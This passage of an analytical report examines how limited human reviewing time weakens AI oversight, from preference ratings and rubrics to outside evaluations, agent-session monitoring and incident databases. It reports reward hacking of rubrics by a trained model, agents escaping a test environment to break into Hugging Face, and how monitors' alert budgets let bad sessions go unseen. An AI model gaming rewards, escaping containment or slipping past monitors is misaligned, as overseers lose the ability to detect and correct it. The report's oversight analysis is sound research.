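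The obvious experiment would randomly give raters either three or fifteen minutes on the same pairs of answers, train a reward model on each set of ratings, and compare the resulting language models. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and outsiders can't easily approximate it with existing data because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, public rating datasets usually don't record raters' time on task or workload.

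### Choosing which answers to rate

Developers can save raters' time by asking them only about the most informative pairs of answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a method for finding these pairs based on the reward model's uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses uncertainty to decide which answers to compare, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends the uncertain pairs to a more capable AI model. Developers can also choose raters by estimating how reliable each one is, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

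These methods may save less than hoped. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared one of them with picking pairs at random on the same budget and found that random selection was hard to beat.

Methods that select the closest calls for rating tend to miss cases in which the reward model is confidently wrong. If 90% of raters overlook a mistake, then after enough ratings the reward model predicts with 90% confidence that the flawed answer will win, so these methods won't select that pair. Random selection would occasionally include it, but another hurried rater would probably overlook the mistake again. To find it, the developer would have to give a few raters much more time on a random sample.

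### Experts and scoring guides

Lawyers can spot a wrong citation that most people would miss, but they are expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 tasks. It valued their time at $48,500, or about $1,600 a task, using hourly rates of $125 for some and $1,000 for others. At those prices, a developer can have experts judge answers to only a small part of what people ask a chatbot, and the rest goes to cheaper raters or to the reward model.

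Experts also take shortcuts. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, has caught some of them using AI to criticise the AI they were supposed to judge.

Selecting raters for consistency is cheaper than hiring experts and can change the results substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters, and the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They think many raters have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up on the spot. More time would not necessarily help those raters.

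Many developers now pay experts to write rubrics, which list what a good piece of work must contain. The Verge and New York Magazine reported on this work in an article published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026). AI companies had begun to worry that chatbots trained on ratings were good at sounding clever but too unreliable to be very useful. They have since spent billions of dollars on expert-written rubrics. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took several hours.

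A guide makes an expert's hours go further because an AI grader can apply it to any number of answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula, in which each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

reward = (sum of *w*ₖ × *s*ₖ) / (sum of *w*ₖ).

Under a rubric, an answer loses no points for a fault that no criterion mentions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a model can exploit this, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises the figures. The trained model gave the better answer on 85.8% of prompts when judged by the rubrics, but AI judges without the rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4%.

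The guides put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should include, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. After training, the model met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, by writing longer answers with more claims. It did worse on criteria about what to avoid. It could also earn safety points by adding a stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor.

A more capable grader reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the grader was correctly applying a guide in which the experts had left a gap. Listing what a good answer contains is probably much quicker than listing everything that could be wrong with a bad one, so an expert in a hurry is likely to leave out the faults.

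Researchers have proposed two fixes. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains against exactly the same scoring guide twice, but this cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the guide and repairs those it finds before training starts, so any it misses remain.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

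In programming and mathematics, developers can often do without raters, since a computer can run the code or check the proof. When Wen and colleagues based their models' rewards on actual correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. But a test covers only what its author thought of, so a program can pass every test and still be insecure or impossible to maintain. Advertising copy and financial analysis have no such test.

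AI models can also do the comparing. They don't tire, and a developer can have them read every answer in full, but they can consistently miss certain kinds of answer. For *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an AI model and two people sorted a language model's answers into five categories. In 50 judgements the AI never used the labels "degraded" or "already correct", while one person used four of the labels and the other used all five. The researchers replaced the AI with another person. Fifty judgements is a small sample, but a reward based on the AI's labels could not have penalised an answer for being degraded.

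A language model in training can learn to exploit these habits as it does those of hurried people. *Rubric Dropout* measures this by having a second, more capable judge from a different family of models grade the same answers. It then counts the criteria that only the first judge marks as met. If both judges overlook the same fault, it isn't counted, and training continues to reward it.

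## Which AI models and behaviours get a human audit?

Training can reward faults that raters miss, so people also check finished models and how they behave in use. Outside evaluators test some models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually by agreement with the developer. Company staff read the warnings that automated monitors raise about AI agents. Evaluators have to choose which models and risks to test, and staff which sessions to review. Whatever they leave out usually goes ahead unexamined.

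### Who examines the models

Outside testing used to rely on many people trying things out. More than 100 testers from 29 countries worked on versions of GPT-4o for OpenAI between early March and late June 2024. Finding out whether a model would deceive its developers takes specialists, who need time. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

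In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who hold no shares in the company, which probably excludes many of the people who know its models best.

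OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will ask whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anybody could detect the reasoning behind it. That is an average of six person-months per question.

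The other three have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with "a handful" of models and some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will begin with a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

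Even six weeks is long compared with the six days investigators had after a serious incident in July 2026. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent those six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. One person reading for ten hours a day would have had less than three minutes per transcript, and ten people sharing the work would have had less than half an hour.

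More investigators could have read the transcripts more carefully, but they couldn't have questioned the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. Access also limits the new arrangements. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

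METR saw more at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check how it reached them. Doubling the number of evaluators would not change these rules, so limited reviewer capacity explains only part of what outside evaluators miss.

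### Models and risks that get less attention

For some models, evaluators' time is clearly the limit. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that "limited capacity" may delay its measurements of a new model or lead it to skip the model. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a developer can't pay it to hire more staff.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It wrote the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. The list has no report on a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although METR also measures public models more briefly. Developers who cooperate therefore get more scrutiny, which is a problem if the others have more to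 hide.

Nine of the 15 reports date from 2025 and only two from the first nine months of 2026. METR has started to assess companies instead of individual models, so the lower count doesn't mean it is doing less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise that METR can repeat at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release something. The exercise can include models that only a company's staff use.

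The Hugging Face incident shows why those models matter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so evaluators who chose models by release date would never have looked at it. METR's choice of the largest training run is a reasonable way to screen models, but it would miss a problem that appeared only in a smaller run.

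Some risks also get more attention than others. OpenAI's examples of what outsiders tested in GPT-5 include long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Manipulation of users gets less attention. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework tracks it. The report also describes a test in which FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini model would talk users into supporting mass violence, even though it refused when asked outright. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. If one outside test can lead to a change that large, similar problems may go unfixed when nobody has time to test for them.

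Human audits probably also cover some languages poorly. The GPT-4o testers spoke 45 languages between them, so OpenAI probably had only a few speakers of many of them. The 2026 assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Even excellent assessments of this kind could miss that a released model gives dangerous advice in Swahili that it would refuse to give in English.

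### Longer tasks need longer tests

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks.

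Longer tasks make testing more expensive even if the number of models stays the same. Ideally, an evaluator pays skilled people to do each task and measures how long they take. Suppose three people attempt each of 50 tasks. If each task takes an hour, that is 150 hours of work, but if each takes 27 hours, it is 4,050. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the hours needed would grow about tenfold a year.

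Evaluators can save time by estimating how long tasks take or by using fewer tasks, but this makes the results less certain. In March, METR (2026) found that its results depended more on analytical choices as AI models solved more of its older tasks. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

Open-ended work is even harder to score because a person has to judge the result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models therefore gave the researchers more to read without doing any of their work for them.

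Slow evaluation can delay a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, and on METR's trend the time horizon doubles in about 16 weeks. METR's workload may not be the reason for the delay, because Anthropic's own report dates from August and the company had a right to request redactions.

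### Can governments fill the gap?

Governments have taken on duties that need the same kind of specialist. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce rules on the most capable models since 2 August 2026. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June directs the government to test such models for cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models for other dangers, but only if developers agree.

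Founders Pledge describes all three bodies as small teams that depend on outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". The gap between powers and capacity looks greatest in the EU, where the AI Office has the strongest powers but lacked the capacity to enforce the standards on manipulation. Founders Pledge granted $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to develop and run tests for the office. Founders Pledge has reason to stress the shortage because it raises money for such grants, but the need for donor funding suggests that the office could not run the tests itself.

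A 30-day limit could quickly overwhelm a small agency. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and a team needs the full 30 days to test each one. One team could test 12 of the 30 models. Three teams could test them all if the releases were evenly spaced. But if four models arrived in the same month, the agency would have to skip one or hurry, because a developer presumably doesn't have to wait more than 30 days.

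Hiring may not solve the shortage of reviewers soon, because companies and governments compete for the same people. METR has staff inside Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI, while the EU relies on FAR.AI and Apart. If each institution ignores the others' demands on these experts, they could become as overstretched as referees who review for many journals.

### An alert budget

Reviewing what AI agents do each day is a much larger job than testing models before release. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites one researcher who thinks agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. In practice, an automated monitor scores every session, and people read the highest-scoring ones, up to their alert budget.

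Suppose that a company's agents run a million sessions a day, ten of them bad, and that staff can review 200. The monitor's scores for normal sessions follow a normal distribution. Scores for bad sessions have the same spread, but their average is three standard deviations higher. That is a good monitor, since a typical bad session scores higher than 99.87% of normal ones. The number of bad sessions that people see follows in three steps:

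1. Staff can read 200 sessions in a million, or 0.02%. By the same cutoff formula as for grant proposals, a session needs a score of Φ⁻¹(0.9998) = 3.54 standard deviations above the normal average.
2. Bad sessions average 3, so one of them must score 0.54 standard deviations above the average for bad sessions.
3. The chance of that is 1 − Φ(0.54), or about 29%, so staff see about three of the ten.

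If the company runs ten times as many sessions with the same staff, they can read only 0.002% of them. The cutoff rises to 4.11, so a bad session must score 1.11 above the average for bad sessions to be read, and the chance of that falls to about 13%.

| | 1 million sessions a day | 10 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 200 | 200 |
| Cutoff, in standard deviations | 3.54 | 4.11 |
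| Bad sessions | 10 | 100 |
| Bad sessions that people see | 3 | 13 |
| Bad sessions that people miss | 7 | 87 |
| Share of reviews that find a bad session | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The last row could mislead a manager because, as the company grows, reviewers find problems more often and waste less time on false alarms, but they also miss 12 times as many bad sessions.

Improving the monitor helps much more than adding reviewers. The company would need about 1,350 reviews a day instead of 200 to see half of the ten bad sessions in the first column, and about 43,000 to see nine of them. At ten million sessions, raising the gap between bad and normal scores from 3 standard deviations to about 3.6 would bring detection back to 29%. Without that improvement, reaching 29% would take ten times as many reviewers.

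The example assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session they open, even though about 197 of the 200 are harmless. That is probably too optimistic, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Real scores are also unlikely to follow a neat curve. If a thousand harmless but odd sessions a day, such as legitimate security tests, scored as highly as the bad ones, reviewers would see fewer than two of the ten bad ones.

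Reviewing a few cases at random can show a funder what its triage misses, but it works badly when bad cases are this rare. With twenty random reviews a day, a company would find one bad session about every 14 years. It learns more by running its monitor on sessions it already knows are bad, as OpenAI does with recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

### How many warnings do people read?

Tarre reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor had read tens of millions of sessions over five months and sent people about 1,000 moderately serious alerts. That is about seven alerts a day, and at most one for every 20,000 sessions. One person could read that many carefully, so these alerts alone would not have overloaded anybody. But we can't tell from these figures why there were so few. Serious misbehaviour may have been rare, or OpenAI may have set the monitor's threshold high enough to keep the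 number manageable, in which case reviewers' capacity limited which sessions were flagged for them at all.

By October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* described four automated layers that come before any human response. The first uses probes to look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The next three are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Each layer saves human time but can also drop a bad session. If each passed on 80% of the bad sessions it received, only 41% would reach a person, and adding human reviewers would not change that.

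Better-behaved models give reviewers fewer flags to read per session. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if staff ran more than twice as many sessions with the new model, reviewers would have more flags to read than before.

None of this helps with unmonitored sessions. OpenAI concluded that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it wasn't running at the time. Extending it to those sessions would have helped more than any number of extra reviewers.

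### Reviewing code that AI wrote

At many software companies, a colleague reads each proposed change before it is added to the shared code. When AI agents write the changes, reviewers can have far more to read. A firm might check whether its reviewers are keeping up by counting how many accepted changes it later undoes.

If a firm's output doubled and the share of reverted changes stayed the same, there was probably no wave of obvious failures, but reviewers may have been catching fewer faults than before.

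Reverts are a poor measure of the faults that reviewers miss. A firm reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is easier than repairing it. A crash soon after release meets all three conditions, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Undoing a change also gets harder as developers build new code on it, so they may repair more faults instead of reverting the changes that caused them.

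The share of reverted changes can therefore stay the same while the code gets worse. Suppose that 5% of proposed changes contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 60% of these, so 2% of changes introduce a fault. If developers later notice half of those faults, the firm reverts 1% of its changes. Now suppose that output doubles, so hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the faults and busy developers later notice only a third of the rest. The firm still reverts 1% of its changes, but 3% now introduce a fault. Because output has doubled, the number of faults has tripled, from two in 100 changes to six in 200.

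A direct check would be to have experienced programmers look for faults in random samples of changes accepted before and after output doubled, with the dates hidden. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of faulty changes from 2% to 3%, they would need to examine about 3,800 changes from each period. At an hour each, that is about four years' work for one person. Planting known faults and counting how many reviewers catch would take far less work. About 100 planted faults at each workload would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. Somebody would have to remove the missed faults before the code went into use.

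## What happens to incident reports that nobody has time to read?

When reviewers miss a fault and it causes harm, an incident report can still help other people avoid the same harm, but only if somebody reads it, checks it and passes on what it contains. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents is too new to show what happens when readers fall behind, so the best evidence comes from computer security.

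### The US National Vulnerability Database

People who find a security flaw in software can have it added to a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies every entry into its National Vulnerability Database, usually within about an hour. Analysts then work out how severe the flaw is, what kind of mistake caused it and which product versions it affects. Security software uses these details to warn organisations when their computers have the flaw. If NIST doesn't analyse an entry, anyone can still read it, but each organisation must do the analysis itself or buy it.

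Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, to about 3.6 times their earlier level, according to NIST (2026). Its analysts finished nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the flaws that now get priority:

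- flaws that attackers are known to have used, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps in a catalogue
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 executive order defines it.

NIST labels other new entries "Not Scheduled" and gave the same label to the whole backlog from before March 2026. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the submitter supplied one.

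The change made the backlog look much smaller overnight. In the blog post *nvd gives up*, Jericho (2026), a long-standing critic of the database, compared its public dashboard before and after the change. The number of entries awaiting analysis fell from 32,495 to 3,255, while the number listed as postponed or unscheduled rose by almost exactly the same amount.

NIST adopted the new criteria because of the volume of entries, although they look like a test of merit because they depend only on the flaw. Until 2024, its analysts generally kept up with everything, and with enough analysts, many of the entries it now leaves unscheduled would get a full analysis. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* defines an unscheduled entry as one that may be outside the database's scope or that NIST may have passed over "due to resource or other concerns", so the label alone doesn't show which reason applies.

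NIST admits that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. One reason is that a flaw enters CISA's catalogue only after somebody has exploited it. A flaw in booking software used by thousands of dentists but not by the government may get no priority until the first attack. NIST argues that such flaws can seriously damage the systems they affect but generally pose less risk to the country as a whole.

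Anyone can email NIST to ask for an analysis, which staff will schedule "as resources allow". This helps users who already suspect that a flaw matters, but it does little for the dentists, who rely on the analysis to find out that they have the flaw.

### Was the backlog caused by a shortage of analysts?

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the database's backlog and traces its start to a lapsed contract. NIST hires nearly all its analysts through one contractor. Managers knew by July 2022 that this company could not bid again, because it no longer counted as a small business. They still had no replacement when the contract ran out in February 2024, and analysis almost stopped. CISA had also withdrawn funding that covered about half the database's budget.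 A new contract followed in May, but the new team wasn't fully trained until November.

NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. To do so, it needed to finish about 6,200 entries a month, but the inspectors estimated that a fully trained team working on nothing else could have finished only 5,300. The backlog instead grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. So NIST didn't have enough analyst time to clear the backlog, although better planning could have prevented much of it.

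NIST also used its time poorly. CISA started its own analysis programme in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 the two agencies had duplicated each other's work on a flaw at least 21,000 times. For months NIST would not use CISA's results because its software could not show who had produced them. NIST also gave analysts other work, such as answering emails from the public, and the new request route will presumably add to that work.

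The inspectors questioned whether NIST needed to score severity so often. They had two specialists independently rate each of 69 flaws, and the ratings matched exactly for only 8. That probably overstates the disagreement, because each rating combines several judgements and all of them had to match. NIST objected that its own analysts get months of training and that a second person checks their scores. Still, if ratings are this noisy, NIST can save time by accepting submitters' scores and lose little accuracy, unless submitters are biased. NIST suspected that some were, but gave the inspectors no evidence.

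Analysts were also slow with the most urgent cases. The inspectors found that 34% of the 226 flaws they reviewed, all known to be in use by attackers, took more than one working day to analyze. The inspectors chose the one-day standard themselves because NIST had not set a deadline. NIST accepted all the recommendations but called the draft unfair. Its lawyers complained that the draft left out legal duties behind some of the work and ignored the surge in submissions that came with AI.

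### What has happened since April

*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) tracks the entries published between 15 April and 15 June. The company behind the analysis sells vulnerability data, so it gains if NIST's service looks poor, but the figures are more favourable than the announcement might suggest.

| Entries published in the first two months | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 13,441 | 100% |
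| Chosen for analysis, at most | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Given a severity score by NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

NIST analysed about four fifths of the entries it had chosen. The median wait also seemed to fall, from more than ten days in January to under two in June. Bos points out that this median leaves out entries still waiting, so it looks best for the most recent months. If half of June's entries take one day and the rest take thirty, a median calculated in mid-June includes only the quick ones and is one day.

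Submissions have continued to rise. Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). If 62% of August's flaws met the criteria, NIST would have had about 6,700 priority entries to analyse that month. By the end of 2025, it had never finished more than 5,000 in a month. Unless its analysts have become much faster, NIST will have to narrow the criteria or let a backlog of priority cases build up.

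The inspectors had projected just over 60,000 flaws for all of 2026. By 13 November the total had passed 100,000, according to the security company VulnCheck, compared with about 48,000 in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the new reports to people searching code with AI. In August NIST asked the public how to automate more of the work (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

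### Reports of flaws that don't exist

AI also makes it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The software company JFrog examined 55 entries from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the invented entries still reached the US government's database, and that one received the maximum severity score of 10. NIST's decision to rely on submitters' scores becomes riskier if more submitters invent both a flaw and its score, though NIST can still overrule a score that is clearly wrong.

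Small projects have fewer people to read such reports. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, paid rewards for reports of security flaws from 2019 until the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments after it received many poor reports, often written with AI. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. At 15%, a maintainer reads about seven reports to find one real flaw, and at 5% they read 20, so finding the same number of flaws takes three times as long.

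A maintainer who has just read 19 false reports may also give the twentieth less attention. The figures from curl and JFrog don't show whether this happens, because they count false reports but not real ones that tired readers dismissed.

### California's reports and the EU's

Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

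Under the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. The law doesn't set a deadline for either. If staff run short of time, they can lawfully leave every public report unread. That could be sensible if many of those reports are mistaken or invented. But the public, including people harmed by a model, may be the only source for incidents that a developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want to report.

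Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was happening. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. It requires the office to publish an anonymised summary each year, but the summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. No count of the reports received in 2026 appears to be public yet.

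State law also requires the same office to report on the lessons of each declared disaster within 180 days. In early 2026, Margolis's *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports* found that the office had completed six of more than 100 such reports since 2017. Another 18 were in progress, including one on a fire from December 2017.

A staff shortage may be one of several reasons the reports are late. In 2019 the office's director told the state auditor that the office had more reports to write and fewer people to write them, and that the same people were busy responding to new disasters. The auditor also blamed local agencies that did not share information, and confusion about when the 180 days begin. The office has since hired more people, but the state's budget analysts could not say whether this had helped. These reports are long studies that depend on many local agencies,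 so their lateness doesn't show that the office will be slow to read a short statement from an AI company.

When incident reports are delayed, others may repeat the same mistakes. During fires in 2017, officials in two areas sent crucial evacuation messages only in English, although many residents did not speak it well. A year later, Butte County did the same during the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The auditor argued that a prompt report on the 2017 fires could have led the county to change its plans, though nobody can know whether it would have, or whether the changes would have saved lives.

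The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for authorities as well as companies. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers must report a serious incident, such as major damage to property, within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The seven-day limit makes it harder for national authorities to leave a report unread, but an understaffed authority could meet it by reading quickly, as overloaded reviewers elsewhere have done.

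### The AI Incident Database

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI failures. Its editors work mostly from public accounts, such as news stories, which anyone can submit. They group accounts of the same event into one incident and label it by hand. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that they had processed more than 5,000 accounts by January 2026.

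McGregor, the database's founder, asked for money because hosting costs had risen and grants suit new projects better than routine upkeep. McGregor hoped to attract sponsors that help other companies comply with AI rules, and offered them early access to the data and a say in how the database develops. Such sponsors could pay for more editors, but they might also favor the kinds of incident their customers ask about. The appeal shows that money is tight, but it gives no figures for the number of editors or the length of the queue, so we can't tell from it whether reports go unread.

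Deciding what belongs in the database also takes judgement. An incident has to involve harm in which an AI system is implicated, and the available accounts often don't show what caused the harm or how bad it was. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. An editor with more time could look for more accounts but couldn't find details that only the company knows.

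Companies have good reasons to keep those details to themselves. McGregor, the database's founder, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the firms that best understand a failure are often the most reluctant to describe it. More editors would not help with incidents that nobody reports.

McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because they have decades of experience in sharing security data and the politics are easier. One of McGregor's examples, the CVE system, collects reports very successfully, but NIST's difficulties suggest that a government should decide who will analyse AI incident reports before it invites thousands of them. In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) says the two biggest problems for any vulnerability database are the time analysis takes, and therefore the size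 of the team, and the fact that the work never ends and keeps growing.

### How NASA reads aviation reports

Aviation shows that an organisation can receive far more reports than it can study closely and still look at all of them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it around 100,000 reports a year about mistakes and near misses. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, and NASA removes names and other identifying details.

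The process has several steps:

1. Analysts with aviation experience screen every report and send out a warning if they see a hazard that needs quick action.
2. They combine reports about the same event.
3. They choose some reports for full analysis, based on what these could teach about safety, and may call the reporter to ask for details.
4. They code the chosen reports and add them to a public database.

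Screening costs much less than analysis. If an analyst needs five minutes to screen a report, 100,000 of them take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for five people. At two hours each, analysing all of them in full would take 200,000 hours, or nearly 120 people. (These times are only illustrative.)

NASA's analysts can therefore decide what to study after looking at what happened. NIST mostly decides based on which product has the flaw, which is quicker but can miss a dangerous flaw in an unlisted product. An AI incident office could use NASA's method if it received short accounts from people who understood what they had seen. It would struggle if each report came with a 200-page log of an agent's actions, or if many reports were invented. California asks for a "short and plain statement", which should make the first review quick.

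### What the counts measure

People use incident counts to judge whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. But an incident appears in the statistics only if somebody notices it, reports it and, in many systems, reviews the report. If *I* incidents happen, a share *r* of them lead to a report, and reviewers examine a share *q* of the reports, then

published count = *I* × *r* × *q*.

The number of incident reports an office reviews each year depends on how many incidents occur, what share of them people report, and how many reports the office can review. Suppose people report 40% of incidents, and the office publishes a yearly total of the reports it has reviewed. It can review 400 a year until it hires more staff in the third year.

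| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| New reports | 400 | 800 | 600 |
| Reports left over from the year before | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Reports reviewed and published | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |

Harm doubles in the second year, but the published count stays the same. In the third year, harm falls by a quarter and the count rises by 150%, because the new staff clear the backlog. A legislator reading the summaries would think AI had become more dangerous in the year it became safer. California's summaries could mislead in this way because the law requires them to cover incidents the office has reviewed since the last summary, regardless of when the incidents happened.

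The vulnerability figures show how much counts depend on effort. The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026 largely because people looked harder, and many of those flaws had presumably been in the software for years. Counts of the flaws that attackers use also vary by source. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use a steady share of about 1.4% of published flaws, which would mean about 670 of those published in 2025. Google counted 127 for that year, probably because it used a narrower definition or saw fewer attacks.

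Relabelling can create false trends too. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, saw unscheduled entries fall from 123,755 to 46,788 in about three weeks and could not tell where they had gone. NIST had announced that it would move many older entries, in batches, to a category for flaws that had changed since their first analysis. That probably explains the fall, which came mostly in steps of about 20,000. Anyone who saw only the totals might have thought that analysts had dealt with 77,000 flaws.

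Priorities also change which incidents the data describe. Since April 2026, NIST's analysed entries have come disproportionately from software that the federal government uses or that counts as critical. A researcher who compared products using only those entries would overestimate the share of flaws found in such software. NASA similarly warns users of its aviation database that the number of reports on a subject cannot show how common it is, only that at least that many people reported it.

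An office can make its figures more useful by publishing how many reports it received, reviewed and left waiting, and by counting incidents by the year they happened. It can also estimate what it has missed by fully reviewing a random sample of the reports it set aside. If it set aside 400 and found 5 serious incidents in a sample of 50, it would estimate about 40 among the 400, though the true number could plausibly range from 15 to 85.

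## Do caps, fees and lotteries select better than overloaded reviewers?

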